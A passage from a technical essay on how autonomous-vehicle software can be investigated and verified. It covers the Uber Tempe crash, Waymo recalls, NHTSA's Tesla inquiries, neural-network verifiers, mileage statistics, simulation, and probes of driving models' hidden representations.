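| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognises an emergency, holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert, plans to slow gradually |

The sensors had picked her up from about 107 metres away, so the darkness did not stop the car from detecting her. The table points instead to the way the software passed information from classification to prediction. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded its earlier positions and treated it as new. Without that history, the software had no velocity for the object and predicted that it would stay put. When a class lasted long enough to build up a new history, the software assumed the usual goal for that class, which for vehicles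 and bicycles was to travel along their lane. It had no such goal for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and it never classified her as a pedestrian.

Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and its rate of increase to 5 metres per second cubed. Within those limits, a car at 72 km/h needs roughly 42 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 2.1 seconds at that speed. A correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact would have left just enough room to stop, but the log shows that the software predicted at that point that she would ride along the next lane.

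By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer stop within its braking limits, and a second design fault took effect. To avoid braking hard for false alarms, Uber had programmed a one-second pause during which the software would check the hazard or the human operator could take over. The software did not alert the operator when the pause began. She had been streaming a television show and was looking down for most of the last six seconds. The software was also designed not to brake hard after the pause if doing so would only make a collision less severe.

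The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how much the pause affected the impact speed. The car hit the woman at about 63 km/h. Immediate braking within Uber's limits would have reduced this to around 56 km/h. With the faster braking build-up of 20 metres per second cubed that Uber later allowed, it would have been about 37 km/h (ignoring any lag in the brakes). So the slow build-up added more to the impact speed than the pause alone did.

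The NTSB found that the system had reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. A monitor that looked for objects whose class kept changing would have detected many such changes from 5.2 seconds before impact onwards. Whether Uber could have used such an alarm depends on how often harmless objects also changed class, which the investigators didn't examine.

After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when its classification changed, allow for people crossing mid-block and remove the pause before braking. It then simulated the crash with its September 2018 software and reported that the car classified the woman correctly from 88 metres and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Volvo also tested its own product, simulating the crash with the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber had switched off. Assuming perfect sensors,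 Volvo found that the braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three.

The log doesn't show why the classifier kept reclassifying the pedestrian, and the NTSB remarked only that identifying objects is hard for any such system. The log also doesn't show why Uber had left jaywalking out of the goals the software could assign to pedestrians. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they sometimes met people crossing mid-block. The investigators attributed the omission to how Uber managed safety risks.

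### Waymo's recall notices

Recall notices sometimes name the faulty part. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, so it stuck out into the next lane. Waymo blamed an incorrect prediction of the pickup's motion in its recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013*, 2024). It updated the software on all 444 affected cars.

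The following May, a Waymo car pulling over in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden utility pole. Waymo reported two faults in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024). The perception system could give such a pole a low "damage score", and the map could lack a hard road edge between the pole and the drivable surface. The collision could happen only if both faults were present, the car's path ran through the pole, and there was no other object nearby that the car would avoid. Waymo corrected the software and the map.

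The blog post *the waymo utility pole crash* (2024) objects that Waymo still hadn't explained why peer review, simulation and road testing hadn't caught the low damage scores for poles. The complaint is fair, because naming a module shows other engineers where to look but doesn't fully explain the cause. In both notices, the "Description of the Cause" field reads "NR", for "not reported".

Waymo's school-bus recall of December 2025 shows how a change in one module can expose a fault in another. An older feature moved Waymo's cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, a software release changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes concluded that it was blocking the bus and drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Waymo described this in NHTSA's *Part 573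 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions, and it repaired 3,067 cars by changing which rule took priority. Fixed interfaces between the modules did not protect the older feature from a change in the predictions it received, but they did let engineers find the connection within weeks.

A later notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), distinguishes detection from response by stating that, on faster roads, a car might detect a flooded lane and slow down but not stop. All these accounts come from Waymo, and outsiders can't check them against the logs, but they are specific enough for a regulator to request the relevant record.

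### What regulators have obtained from Tesla

NHTSA's inquiries into Tesla's Full Self-Driving have so far produced less specific findings. One, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), covers about 2.9 million vehicles and concerns cars that ran red lights or drove the wrong way. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), the agency told Tesla it would assess how well FSD detects signals, signs and lane markings and how it responds to them.

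A modular car logs what it detects separately from how it responds. If its list of detected traffic lights includes a red one and the car still crosses the stop line, the planner or its rules are at fault. Tesla's driving network doesn't work from such a list. Even if engineers prompted it for the light's colour and it output "red", that wouldn't prove that the colour influenced the decision to drive on.

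The most detailed public findings come from an older inquiry into crashes in glare, fog and dust, which NHTSA moved to a more advanced stage in March 2026 with *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The agency had identified nine incidents, one of them fatal, and was concerned that the software failed to detect when its cameras could no longer see well enough, or warned the driver too late. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had "lost track of or never detected" a vehicle ahead.

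That phrase resembles the Tempe findings and suggests that Tesla had some record of detected vehicles. But the public summary doesn't show whether the system in each crash lost track of a vehicle or never detected it. The inquiry is also a poor test of end-to-end driving, because the fatal crash took place in November 2023, before Tesla moved FSD to a single network, and the summary doesn't give a software version for each incident.

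Tesla estimated that a later update to its visibility warnings might have affected three of the nine incidents. NHTSA doesn't explain how Tesla reached this number, or say whether "affected" means a prevented crash or only an earlier warning. Tesla also told the agency that limits in its data and labelling kept it from finding all relevant crashes in a uniform way, so the agency suspects under-reporting.

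Some of the difficulty comes from late and redacted crash reports rather than from neural networks. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA questioned why Tesla had filed many crash reports several months or more after the event. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two cases in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged, and Tesla had redacted the reasons from the public reports. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, also encountered redacted federal records. A company with a fully modular system could withhold just as much. The public record therefore doesn't show how much of the missing explanation Tesla is withholding and how much nobody has.

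Ordinary vehicle data can still settle important questions about a crash. In June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, after its driver had engaged FSD. According to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down, and the car was traveling at more than 70 mph (113 km/h) when it crashed. Investigators can interpret pedal positions without knowing how the driving software works. If FSD had set that speed, the same data would have recorded it without showing the reason for it.

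### Replaying the network

Without a log of intermediate outputs, engineers can investigate a decision mainly by running the network again. If the car saved its sensor data, including data from any earlier driving the network was using as memory, they can feed the data into the same version of the network and reproduce the decision. They can then edit the data and see whether the decision changes. If *a*(*x*) is the acceleration the network commands for the recorded input *x*, and *x′* is the edited input, the effect of the edit is *a*(*x′*) − *a*(*x*).

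Suppose an end-to-end policy had been driving in Tempe and had held its speed 2.5 seconds before impact. If engineers erased the bicycle from the images, left the woman on foot, and found that the network now braked at 5 metres per second squared, they would know that the bicycle affected whether the network braked in this scene. Anyone with the network and the data could repeat the test. It doesn't depend on the network's verbal explanation, which may have little to do with how it chose the action.

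If they erase the woman too and the command is still the same as in the original run, her presence did not affect it. The network may have failed to detect her against the dark road, or it may have detected her and predicted that she would wait. The first problem calls for more training data from night driving, and the second for more examples of people who cross without waiting. Engineers could move her a metre into the car's lane and run the test again. If the network brakes, it can apparently respond to a person in that light. That favours the second explanation but doesn't prove it, because the move may also have put her in a brighter part of the headlight beam.

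Editing has other pitfalls. If glare and a dark coat would each have been enough to hide the pedestrian, removing only one changes nothing, and an engineer who tests them separately may wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Erasing a bicycle can leave a smudge unlike anything in the training data, and the network may be reacting to the smudge. Once the car starts to brake in the edited run, the rest of the recording no longer matches what the car would have seen, so any claim that it would have stopped in time also depends on a simulator. When Tesla reran an old close pass of a pedestrian with a newer policy, it showed at most that the newer network does better in that scene, not why the older one drove so close.

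Modular software allows a more precise experiment, because engineers can edit the quantities passed between modules as well as the images. Uber changed several things in its re-simulation, so the result doesn't show which change prevented the crash. But its engineers could have kept every mistaken classification from that night and restored only the discarded positions. If the software had then predicted that the woman would keep walking across the road, they would have known that the original prediction failed because of the lost position history, not the wrong labels alone. To run the same experiment on an end-to-end policy, engineers would first have to find which of its internal values track her, if any do.

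## How much can be verified when only sensor input and action are visible?

When an end-to-end policy turns camera images directly into steering and acceleration commands, engineers can read only the images and the commands. They can try to prove properties of the network as a mathematical function, or they can drive the whole car and count failures. A proof requires an exact statement of what the network must do, and for most of road safety nobody knows how to write that statement in terms of pixels.

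### The specification problem

For a modular planner, "do not hit pedestrians" can be written as ‖*p*(*t*) − *qᵢ*(*t*)‖ > *r* for every pedestrian *i* and every time *t*, where *p*(*t*) is the car's position, *qᵢ*(*t*) is the pedestrian's position, and *r* is a safety margin. The braking proof worked because the planner received the pedestrian's distance as a number.

An end-to-end policy receives brightness values, 921,600 of them for one 640-by-480 colour image. To state a rule about a person in the car's path, engineers would have to define the set of all such arrays that show one, in any coat, posture or light. In *How Safe Am I Given What I See?*, Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin (2024) attribute much of the difficulty of assuring end-to-end controllers to the lack of a small set of interpretable states.

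Researchers do write specifications for image-based controllers, but these tend to rely on a word that is hard to define. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), for example, includes the specification that the network "always predicts a *RIGHT* turn if the input image indicates a *RIGHT* turn". A person or another network still has to decide which images indicate a right turn.

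One workaround is to train a small classifier to recognise a property of the scene, such as a bend to the right. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) attached such a classifier near the output layers of an Audi network that computes a car's next waypoint and orientation. A verifier can then try to prove that the waypoint lies within a suitable range whenever the classifier reports a bend. The proof doesn't cover images in which the classifier misses a bend.

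Another workaround is to replace the camera with a generative network that produces an image from a few state variables. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) describes joining such a network to the controller of a taxiing aircraft. The combined network's inputs are the distance from the centre line, the heading error and two numbers that vary the surroundings. Engineers can state properties over these inputs, but the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so the controller's behaviour on a worn centre line remains unverified if the generator never draws one.

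### What neural-network verifiers can prove

A *neural-network verifier* is a program that takes a trained network, a set of inputs and a permitted set of outputs, and tries to prove that no input in the set leads to a forbidden output. The inputs are often all the images close to one recorded image *x*:

if |*x′ⱼ* − *xⱼ*| ≤ *ε* for every pixel value *j*, then *f*(*x′*) lies in *Y*

Here *f* is the network, *ε* is the largest change allowed to any pixel value, and *Y* might be all steering angles within one degree of the original.

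The verifier can't run the network on every such image, so it passes ranges of values through the layers. Take a toy network whose single input *x* lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Its output is the sum of two hidden units, max(0, 2*x* − 1) and max(0, 1 − 2*x*). Each unit lies between 0 and 0.2, so the output must lie between 0 and 0.4. This bound is correct but loose, because the two units are never positive together and the true maximum is 0.2. If the verifier splits the input range at 0.5 and bounds each half separately, one unit is zero in each half, and the bound becomes exact. Modern tools use tighter bounds than these simple ranges and split repeatedly, which can take a very long time on a large network.

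Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report what 13 such tools achieved in July 2026. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by finding a counterexample. A tool that researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with an AI coding agent came second, with 3,108, so the software may now improve quickly. Four of the benchmarks give an idea of the range:

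| Benchmark | Parameters | Property |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advice to aircraft on avoiding collisions obeys written rules |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label stays the same if each pixel value changes by up to 1/255 |
| MetaRoom | 466,000–7.4 million | The label stays the same if an indoor camera moves by about 0.01 mm or turns by about 0.00025 degrees |
| VGGNet-16 | 138 million | The label stays the same if between one pixel and all of them change slightly |

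The largest of these networks is about one-seventieth the size of NVIDIA's 10-billion-parameter Alpamayo. The choice of problems also helps explain the high success rate. The transformer benchmark uses networks with fewer layers to make verification manageable, and they label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. An object detector in the competition takes images of 52 by 52 pixels. The proposer of another benchmark first ran 60,000 tasks on classifiers of small images, and α,β-CROWN failed to settle 2,994 of them within 1,000 seconds each.

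Even an unlimited verifier could not establish road safety by proving the pixel property, which means only that a network is consistent near one image, not that it is right. If the network overlooks a pedestrian in the recorded image, the verifier may well prove that it overlooks her in every nearby image too. When she takes one step, many pixels change by far more than 1/255. Raising *ε* to allow for this doesn't help much, because a range wide enough to include the night-time version of a scene also includes images that no camera could take, as Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher point out in *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026).

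ACAS Xu avoids the problem because its five inputs describe the state of the aircraft. Its designers could write safety rules directly in terms of those inputs, as they could for a conventional planner.

### Proving steering between two test conditions

Ghalan and colleagues at Western Michigan University looked for a set of images that is realistic and small enough to verify. They worked in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, on a highway and on an urban arterial road with tighter corners. For each road, they trained one steering network only on clear conditions and another on clear, foggy, night and low-sun conditions. Because verification takes longer as networks grow, they trained these networks to imitate a larger one. The networks had 5,152 to 101,888 hidden units. A conventional controller held the car at 20 mph.

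The team rendered each camera position twice, once in clear conditions and once in, say, fog. They then defined every blend of the two images:

*x*(*s*) = *x*(clear) + *s* · (*x*(fog) − *x*(clear)), for *s* between 0 and 1

The verifier therefore had one unknown number to deal with at each position, the strength *s*, instead of thousands of independent pixels.

The safety limit on steering error comes from how far the car could drift sideways. The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.164, which leaves 0.668 metres on each side. A constant steering error Δ*δ* (in radians) moves a car with wheelbase *L* and speed *v* sideways by *v*²*T*²Δ*δ*/(2*L*) after *T* seconds. When *T* is 1.85 seconds, an error of about 0.84 degrees uses up the whole margin. The verifier split the range of *s* into 16 pieces at each position, bounded how far the steering could move from its clear-weather value, and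 averaged those deviations along the route. A network was "certified" if no choice of strengths could push the average beyond the limit.

The team also had every network drive in the simulator with each condition at full strength. The table lists the driving result first and the verifier's result second.

| Road and training | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear only | Passed, certified | Failed, not certified | Failed, not certified |
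| Highway, mixed | Passed, certified | Passed, certified | Passed, certified |
| Arterial, clear only | Failed, not certified | Failed, not certified | Failed, not certified |
| Arterial, mixed | Passed, not certified | Passed, not certified | Passed, certified |

The two methods agree in 10 of 12 cases. The highway agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because the team used the highway laps to choose *T*, although the highway verdicts stay the same over a fair range of *T* values. The team kept the same *T* for the arterial.

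In the two cases of disagreement, the verifier could set a different strength at each of 133 positions, about 14 metres apart. It found patterns that raised the average steering error to 1.18 times the limit in fog and 1.21 times at night. Real fog is patchy but unlikely to match the worst pattern exactly. The network does make these errors on those images, however, and testing would be very unlikely to find the patterns, because ten strengths at each position make 10¹³³ combinations. The calculation took a few minutes on one graphics processor.

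The evidence is weaker for the paper's main claim, that failures can lie between test conditions. For the clear-trained network on the arterial, the average error was 0.69 times the limit in full-strength fog and 1.01 times the limit at a strength of 0.41. For low sun, it was 0.37 at full strength and 1.87 at a strength of 0.60. Checking only the full-strength images would have certified the network in both conditions. Ghalan and colleagues conclude that the intermediate strengths explain why the car left its lane. But a weakness at 0.41 can't explain why the car left its lane on every lap at full strength.

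The averaging may be a better explanation. If the steering is wrong by five times the limit at ten positions in a row and perfect at the other 123, the average error is only 0.38 times the limit, yet the car would have left its lane within a second or so. Errors to the left also cancel errors to the right. The team averaged because judging by the single worst image rejected networks that drove cleanly. But the certificate bounds only the average steering error, so a certified car could still leave its lane. The certified arterial network in low sun used its entire 0.668-metre margin while driving. Nobody has tested driving at the intermediate strengths, which the team plans to do next.

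The method improves on arbitrary pixel changes because each set of images corresponds to a condition drivers encounter. But it uses the network's clear-weather steering as the reference, so it can't detect a mistake that the network makes in all conditions. The property it checks also doesn't cover other road users.

### How many miles are enough?

Testing the whole car avoids the specification problem, since a collision is easy to recognise. The difficulty is the number of miles. Suppose serious crashes happen independently at an average rate of *λ* per mile. The probability of driving *n* miles without one is *e*^(−*λn*). To find the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, set this probability to 5%:

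*e*^(−*λn*) = 0.05, so *λ* = ln(20)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the statistical rule of three, a developer needs 3 × 100 million, or 300 million, miles without an event to show a rate below 1 per 100 million miles. If one event occurs, the 3 becomes 4.74 and the requirement rises to 474 million miles.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) gives a test distance of 30 million miles, at 30 mph, to show that a car matches a human rate of one fatal accident per million hours, and 30 billion miles to show that it is a thousand times safer. These distances are too short for 95% confidence. A car exactly at the target rate would have a 37% chance of completing its test without a fatal accident, so 95% confidence requires three times the distance. Showing an improvement over the human rate takes even more driving. Ghalan and colleagues cite an estimate of 6.62 billion test kilometres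 for a road that has one fatal accident per 662 million kilometres.

Less serious crashes are common enough to measure. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) counts 648 reported Waymo crashes over an estimated 116 million driverless miles between June 2025 and April 2026, or 5.6 per million miles, with a sampling error of about ±8%. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises earlier work by Kusano and colleagues, who found 80% fewer injury crashes than a human benchmark after only 7.1 million Waymo miles. With 56.7 million miles, they could compare eleven types of crash separately. These results are good evidence about ordinary injuries, but they are evidence about deaths only if fatal crashes fall along with minor ones. That assumption could fail for a policy with one rare and severe failure.

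The rule of three also assumes that miles are independent. If a fleet repeats the same streets in the same weather, it may have a clean record only because it hasn't encountered the conditions in which it fails. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that an assessor who doubts independence can eventually lose confidence in the claimed rate as failure-free miles accumulate, because strongly correlated outcomes would also produce a long run without failures.

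Evidence gathered before a road test can reduce the number of miles the test needs. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) starts from an assessor's prior confidence that a car meets its engineering target, and calculates how many fatality-free miles would support a claim. If that confidence is fairly high, driving the distance may become feasible, according to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021). In a modular car, the detector's test results and the braking proof could justify some of this confidence. Developers of a policy with nothing readable inside lose the proof and have fewer other sources of confidence, which makes it harder to reduce the miles.

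### Does the evidence survive retraining?

The calculation assumes a fixed failure rate, but retraining can change a network's response to any image. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* requires the tests behind a reliability claim to use the same software version. It says that reusing evidence from one version for another is probably infeasible when the machine-learning component's behaviour can't be explained.

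Taken literally, this makes the 300-million-mile test almost impossible. Waymo passed 200 million driverless miles in February 2026 and 270 million by the end of June. At that pace, it would have to freeze its software for about a year and a half to complete the test. The 648 crashes above already span three software versions.

When driving conditions change, earlier driving can still count as partial evidence of safety. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) calculated how much winter driving should count for a car that moves to summer driving. They assumed 90% confidence that summer was no more dangerous than winter and took the most pessimistic result compatible with their assumptions. In their example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios counted for as much as about 120 summer ones. With 200 summer scenarios already complete,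 the winter evidence raised confidence in the safety claim from 84.4% to 89.9%, and further winter driving would have added little.

The software in this example stayed the same. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues name retraining as another change that puts old evidence in doubt, but leave software changes to future work. To use their method after retraining, a developer would need reason to believe that the new policy is no worse than the old one. Rerunning stored scenes with the new policy provides some evidence of this. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study of several companies, proposes adding failures and human interventions from the road to such regression tests. It also found that companies decide on releases using a mix of measurements, requirements and engineering judgement, with no universal threshold. If a new policy passes 10,000 scenes chosen at random from past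 driving, the rule of three puts its failure rate on similar scenes below 3 in 10,000. A test of this size would catch a badly damaged policy but not a new fault that appears once in a million scenes.

Strictly speaking, replacing the detector in a modular car also makes the old whole-car mileage out of date, but the braking proof still holds if the new detector meets the old requirement.

### What simulation has to get right

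Closed-loop simulation costs less per mile than road testing and shows what happens after a policy makes a mistake. It can also simulate a child running into the road thousands of times. Guan and colleagues describe a cheaper form that can reveal when a policy plans a path through a pedestrian, but the other traffic is recorded and doesn't react, as in open-loop testing.

If a policy completes 300 million simulated miles without a fatal crash, its simulated fatal crash rate is below 1 per 100 million miles, but its real rate could be higher because of flaws in the simulator. The same bound holds on real roads only if the difference between the two rates is also tiny, and measuring such a small difference directly would take roughly as many real miles as the simulation was meant to replace. Simulation is much better suited to finding failures, which engineers can then try to reproduce on a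 test track, and to comparing two versions of a policy in the same scenes.

For these uses, the policy must react to the images as it would to real ones, even if the images aren't perfect. Ghalan and colleagues first tried a standard formula for fog. It accounted for about 85% of the variation in CARLA's own fog images of the road, but the steering network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to CARLA's, so they abandoned the formula. Both kinds of fog were artificial, and the step from CARLA to a real foggy road remains untested. A modular planner needs less realism because engineers can feed it simulated object lists, as the company Five did, whereas an end-to-end policy needs a rendered image for every camera at every step.

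Interventions raise a similar problem because when a safety driver or an automatic monitor brakes, the log doesn't show whether the policy would have crashed. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, explain that assessors have to use a model to reconstruct what would have happened, including how other road users would have responded. They also show that when records count failures without distinguishing missed dangers from false alarms, assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even if they try to be cautious.

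Engineers can also deliberately degrade the sensor data and measure how much worse the policy's decisions become. In *Safety Risk Framework for Autonomous Driving Systems Under Perception Degradation*, a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, Delcore (2026) did this with two research networks, UniAD and ST-P3, under 24 test conditions covering weather, lighting, image distortion and sensor failure. A score called Total Risk combined how soon an incident would occur, how close the car came to it and how severe the impact would be. Delcore then trained a separate model to predict how far this score would depart from its value in normal conditions, and proposes running that model in the car as a warning system.

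Predictors trained on severe conditions worked reliably on milder ones, but those trained on mild conditions failed badly on severe ones. This is a reason to include the worst weather when building such a predictor. The policy itself still needs testing in milder weather, because some of the largest steering errors in the arterial study came at intermediate severity.

The predictor used the networks' extra outputs, such as detected objects, and those from the earliest stages were the most informative. When cameras failed, UniAD detected nothing, while ST-P3 reported objects that weren't there. An engineer who could see only the planned path might see the same bad swerve in both cases and be unable to tell that the two networks need different safeguards. Total Risk can score any policy that outputs a path, but the framework's predictor needs other outputs as well.

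### Failure analysis without modules

Safety engineers also reason about faults before testing. In *failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA), they list each component, the ways it can fail and the consequences. One row for a modular car might read "detector, missing value, pedestrian absent from list, car doesn't brake". In *fault tree analysis*, they start from an accident and work backwards to the combinations of faults that could cause it.

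*HySAFE-AI* (Pitale, Frtunikj et al., 2025) explains why both methods work poorly on end-to-end models. The methods assume components that either work or fail, causes that an engineer can trace, and behaviour that is stable over time. A large network has millions of interacting parameters, and its errors are matters of degree that depend on context. A conventional fault tree would show the whole policy as a single box.

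The researchers, from NVIDIA, divided the box by architecture instead. They combined parts of two published driving models into a reference design with an image encoder, a denoiser that refines the hidden representation, a trajectory planner and other blocks. Then they matched traditional FMEA terms to the failures of neural networks, so that "incorrect value" could mean a hallucinated object. Experts scored each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiplied the three numbers. Four of the eight rows were:

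| Part | Failure | Severity × frequency × detection | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoiser at reduced numerical precision | Imaginary obstacles or pedestrians | 9 × 7 × 4 | 252 |
| Attention over time | Wrong forecast of other road users' motion in bad weather | 9 × 7 × 4 | 252 |
| Training data | No e-scooters or other new road users | 9 × 6 × 4 | 216 |
| Trajectory planner | Physically impossible manoeuvres | 10 × 5 × 3 | 150 |

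Pitale and colleagues used the findings to add a monitor for unfamiliar inputs, a physics-based check on trajectories and a component that chooses among plans. They report that these additions significantly lowered the scores, and that failures a single fault could have caused now require two or more faults together.

The exercise is useful for finding gaps in a design. The scores are less informative, because they come from expert judgement and small changes reorder them. If the experts had rated the first failure 3 for detection instead of 4, its score would have dropped to 189, below the score for outdated training data. The links between parts and effects are also much less certain than in a pipeline, where an engineer can delete a pedestrian from an object list and watch what the planner does, but nobody can be sure whether a fault in the denoiser will cause a phantom pedestrian or a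 missed one. The method also requires detailed knowledge of the architecture, so an outside assessor who sees only images and commands can't use it.

### What modular systems could and couldn't do

Engineers who can see only images and commands lose both the proof about braking and the separate measurement of perception error that supports it. More computing power wouldn't restore either.

Other checks remain possible but require more testing. Suppose 1,000 visual conditions and 1,000 traffic situations matter. If a fixed interface separates perception from planning, engineers can test each set separately, in about 2,000 tests. Without the interface, any condition might interact with any situation, so there are a million combinations to consider. Sampling and simulation reduce the work, but engineers must repeat much of it after each retraining.

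Modular cars have never had a definition of "pedestrian" in terms of pixels either. *Certified Control* (2021) gave this as the reason developers use machine learning for perception, and also said that verification tools couldn't handle the size of deep networks. The tools have since improved a good deal, but the missing definition still limits them. The rule of three applies to both designs, so a modular car also needs 300 million event-free miles if its developers rely on driving alone.

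## Do learned policies contain a readable state, and do they act on it?

A network that steers around a pedestrian without producing an object list may still compute the pedestrian's position internally. To test whether the trained network's hidden representation contains a quantity such as the car's speed, engineers train a *probe*, a small model that predicts the quantity from that representation. An accurate probe would recover part of the old state estimate, but showing that the policy bases its actions on that quantity takes a different kind of experiment.

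### How a probe works

Winter, Englmeier and Flohr (*Speed in the Blind Spot*, 2026) probed vision-language models, which developers build VLAs on. They used nuScenes, a public dataset of drives in Boston and Singapore. Their procedure for reading the car's own speed had five steps.

1. They showed a model five frames from the front camera, half a second apart, and asked how fast the car was going. They saved the hidden representation at the end of the question, together with the true speed. They did this for 6,000 moments from 547 drives and left the model's weights unchanged.
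2. They compressed each representation to 128 numbers, keeping the combinations that varied most between examples.
3. They fitted a linear map from those numbers to the speed.
4. They tested the map on 5,419 moments from 150 other drives.
5. They compared its error with that of the model's own answers and with that of a constant guess.

The third step uses ridge regression. If *zᵢ* is the compressed representation for example *i* and *yᵢ* is the true speed, the fitting program chooses the weights *w* and the constant *b* that minimise

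Σ (*w* · *zᵢ* + *b* − *yᵢ*)² + *λ*‖*w*‖²

The first term is the squared error. The second penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to fit chance patterns in the training examples.

For the three models tested this way, the probes' mean error was 4.7 to 5.8 km/h, while the models' verbal answers were off by 10.2 to 16.8 km/h. Always guessing 20.2 km/h would have given an error of 10.5 km/h, so even the best verbal answers were hardly better than ignoring the video, although the hidden representations contained a much better estimate. Training one of the models, Qwen3-VL, to report speed reduced its verbal error from 10.4 to 2.9 km/h.

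Testing a probe on separate drives is essential because two frames half a second apart are nearly identical. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, the probe can score well by recognising the street. *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) takes the same precaution when choosing *λ* by keeping all the examples from one clip or driving log together.

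### When the probe does the work itself

A large neural network trained on raw camera pixels and recorded speeds will learn to estimate speed, but this reveals nothing about the policy because the network never uses it. A large probe attached to one of the policy's hidden layers can do much the same, because early layers retain a lot of the image. Researchers therefore prefer linear probes, which can only compute a weighted sum of the layer's values.

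Even a linear probe can succeed just because the quantity it predicts was already in the model's input. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) probed four robot VLAs for gripper position and reached an *R*² of 0.81 to 1.00, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. But some of these models receive the robot's position measurements as input, and their probes may simply be recovering those. Probes for the robot's next movements, which the policy has to work out, were less accurate.

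*Depth-Wise Probing and Pruning of the Planning Token* (2026) studied a driving VLA with 32 layers. In scenes where the navigation command varied enough to test, a probe could read it from the first hidden layer with 95 to 98% accuracy. Driving policies usually receive this command as an input. When the researchers passed each layer's representation to the model's unchanged planner, the average path error fell from 6.23 metres at the start of the network to 2.11 metres at the end. In most kinds of scene, half the improvement had come by about the fifteenth layer. The command was therefore readable long before the planner could make good use of the representation.

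Several comparisons help to separate the policy's work from the probe's:

| What researchers compare the probe with | Explanation they are testing |
|---|---|
| A constant guess | The quantity hardly varies |
| Probes trained on shuffled true values | The probe fits chance patterns |
| The same kind of probe on the raw input | The quantity was easy to read before the policy processed anything |
| A predictor that uses only the command, the vehicle's own motion and the planned path | Engineers could work out the quantity from what they can already read |

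Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, used two of these. They trained probes to predict how a robot's view, in the network's own encoding, would change over the next 1 to 30 steps. Probes on the inner layers of OpenVLA, a model with 7 billion parameters, beat probes on the encoded image that enters those layers. All 123 probes with any predictive ability also beat versions trained on shuffled values. These results show that the inner layers make the coming change easier to read, which is a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that OpenVLA contains a "world model". The robot might move in exactly the same way if that information were missing.

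The last comparison in the table is the most relevant to oversight. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies it to VAD, an end-to-end planner, by comparing 24 readable numbers with the same 24 plus 512 hidden ones. Engineers don't need a probe if the hidden numbers add nothing.

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared probes on hidden layers with probes on the raw input. The policies drove in a simulator built on Waymo's recordings and received the positions of other vehicles directly, not camera images. The probes had to predict which square of an 8-by-8 grid a nearby vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. Probes on the hidden layers predicted this better than probes on the raw input. For policies trained to imitate human drivers, however, most of the gain came from easy cases such as vehicles going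 straight, and the gain was much smaller for vehicles turning or reversing.

### What probes find in driving models

A car measures its own speed at the wheels, but it needs its sensors to find out how fast other vehicles are moving, and probes did badly at recovering those speeds. Winter and colleagues marked one vehicle in the image and tested whether probes could tell if it was stopped, slow or moving at more than 18 km/h. Random guessing scores about 33% on their measure, which weights the three classes equally. Across six general-purpose models, probes scored 29 to 50% for the marked vehicle and 74 to 82% for the car's own speed.

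Probes read the marked vehicle's speed better from the representation that followed a question about the camera car's own speed (a median of 52.5%) than from the one that followed a question about the marked vehicle (39.2%). Winter and colleagues infer that these models organise motion mainly around the camera car.

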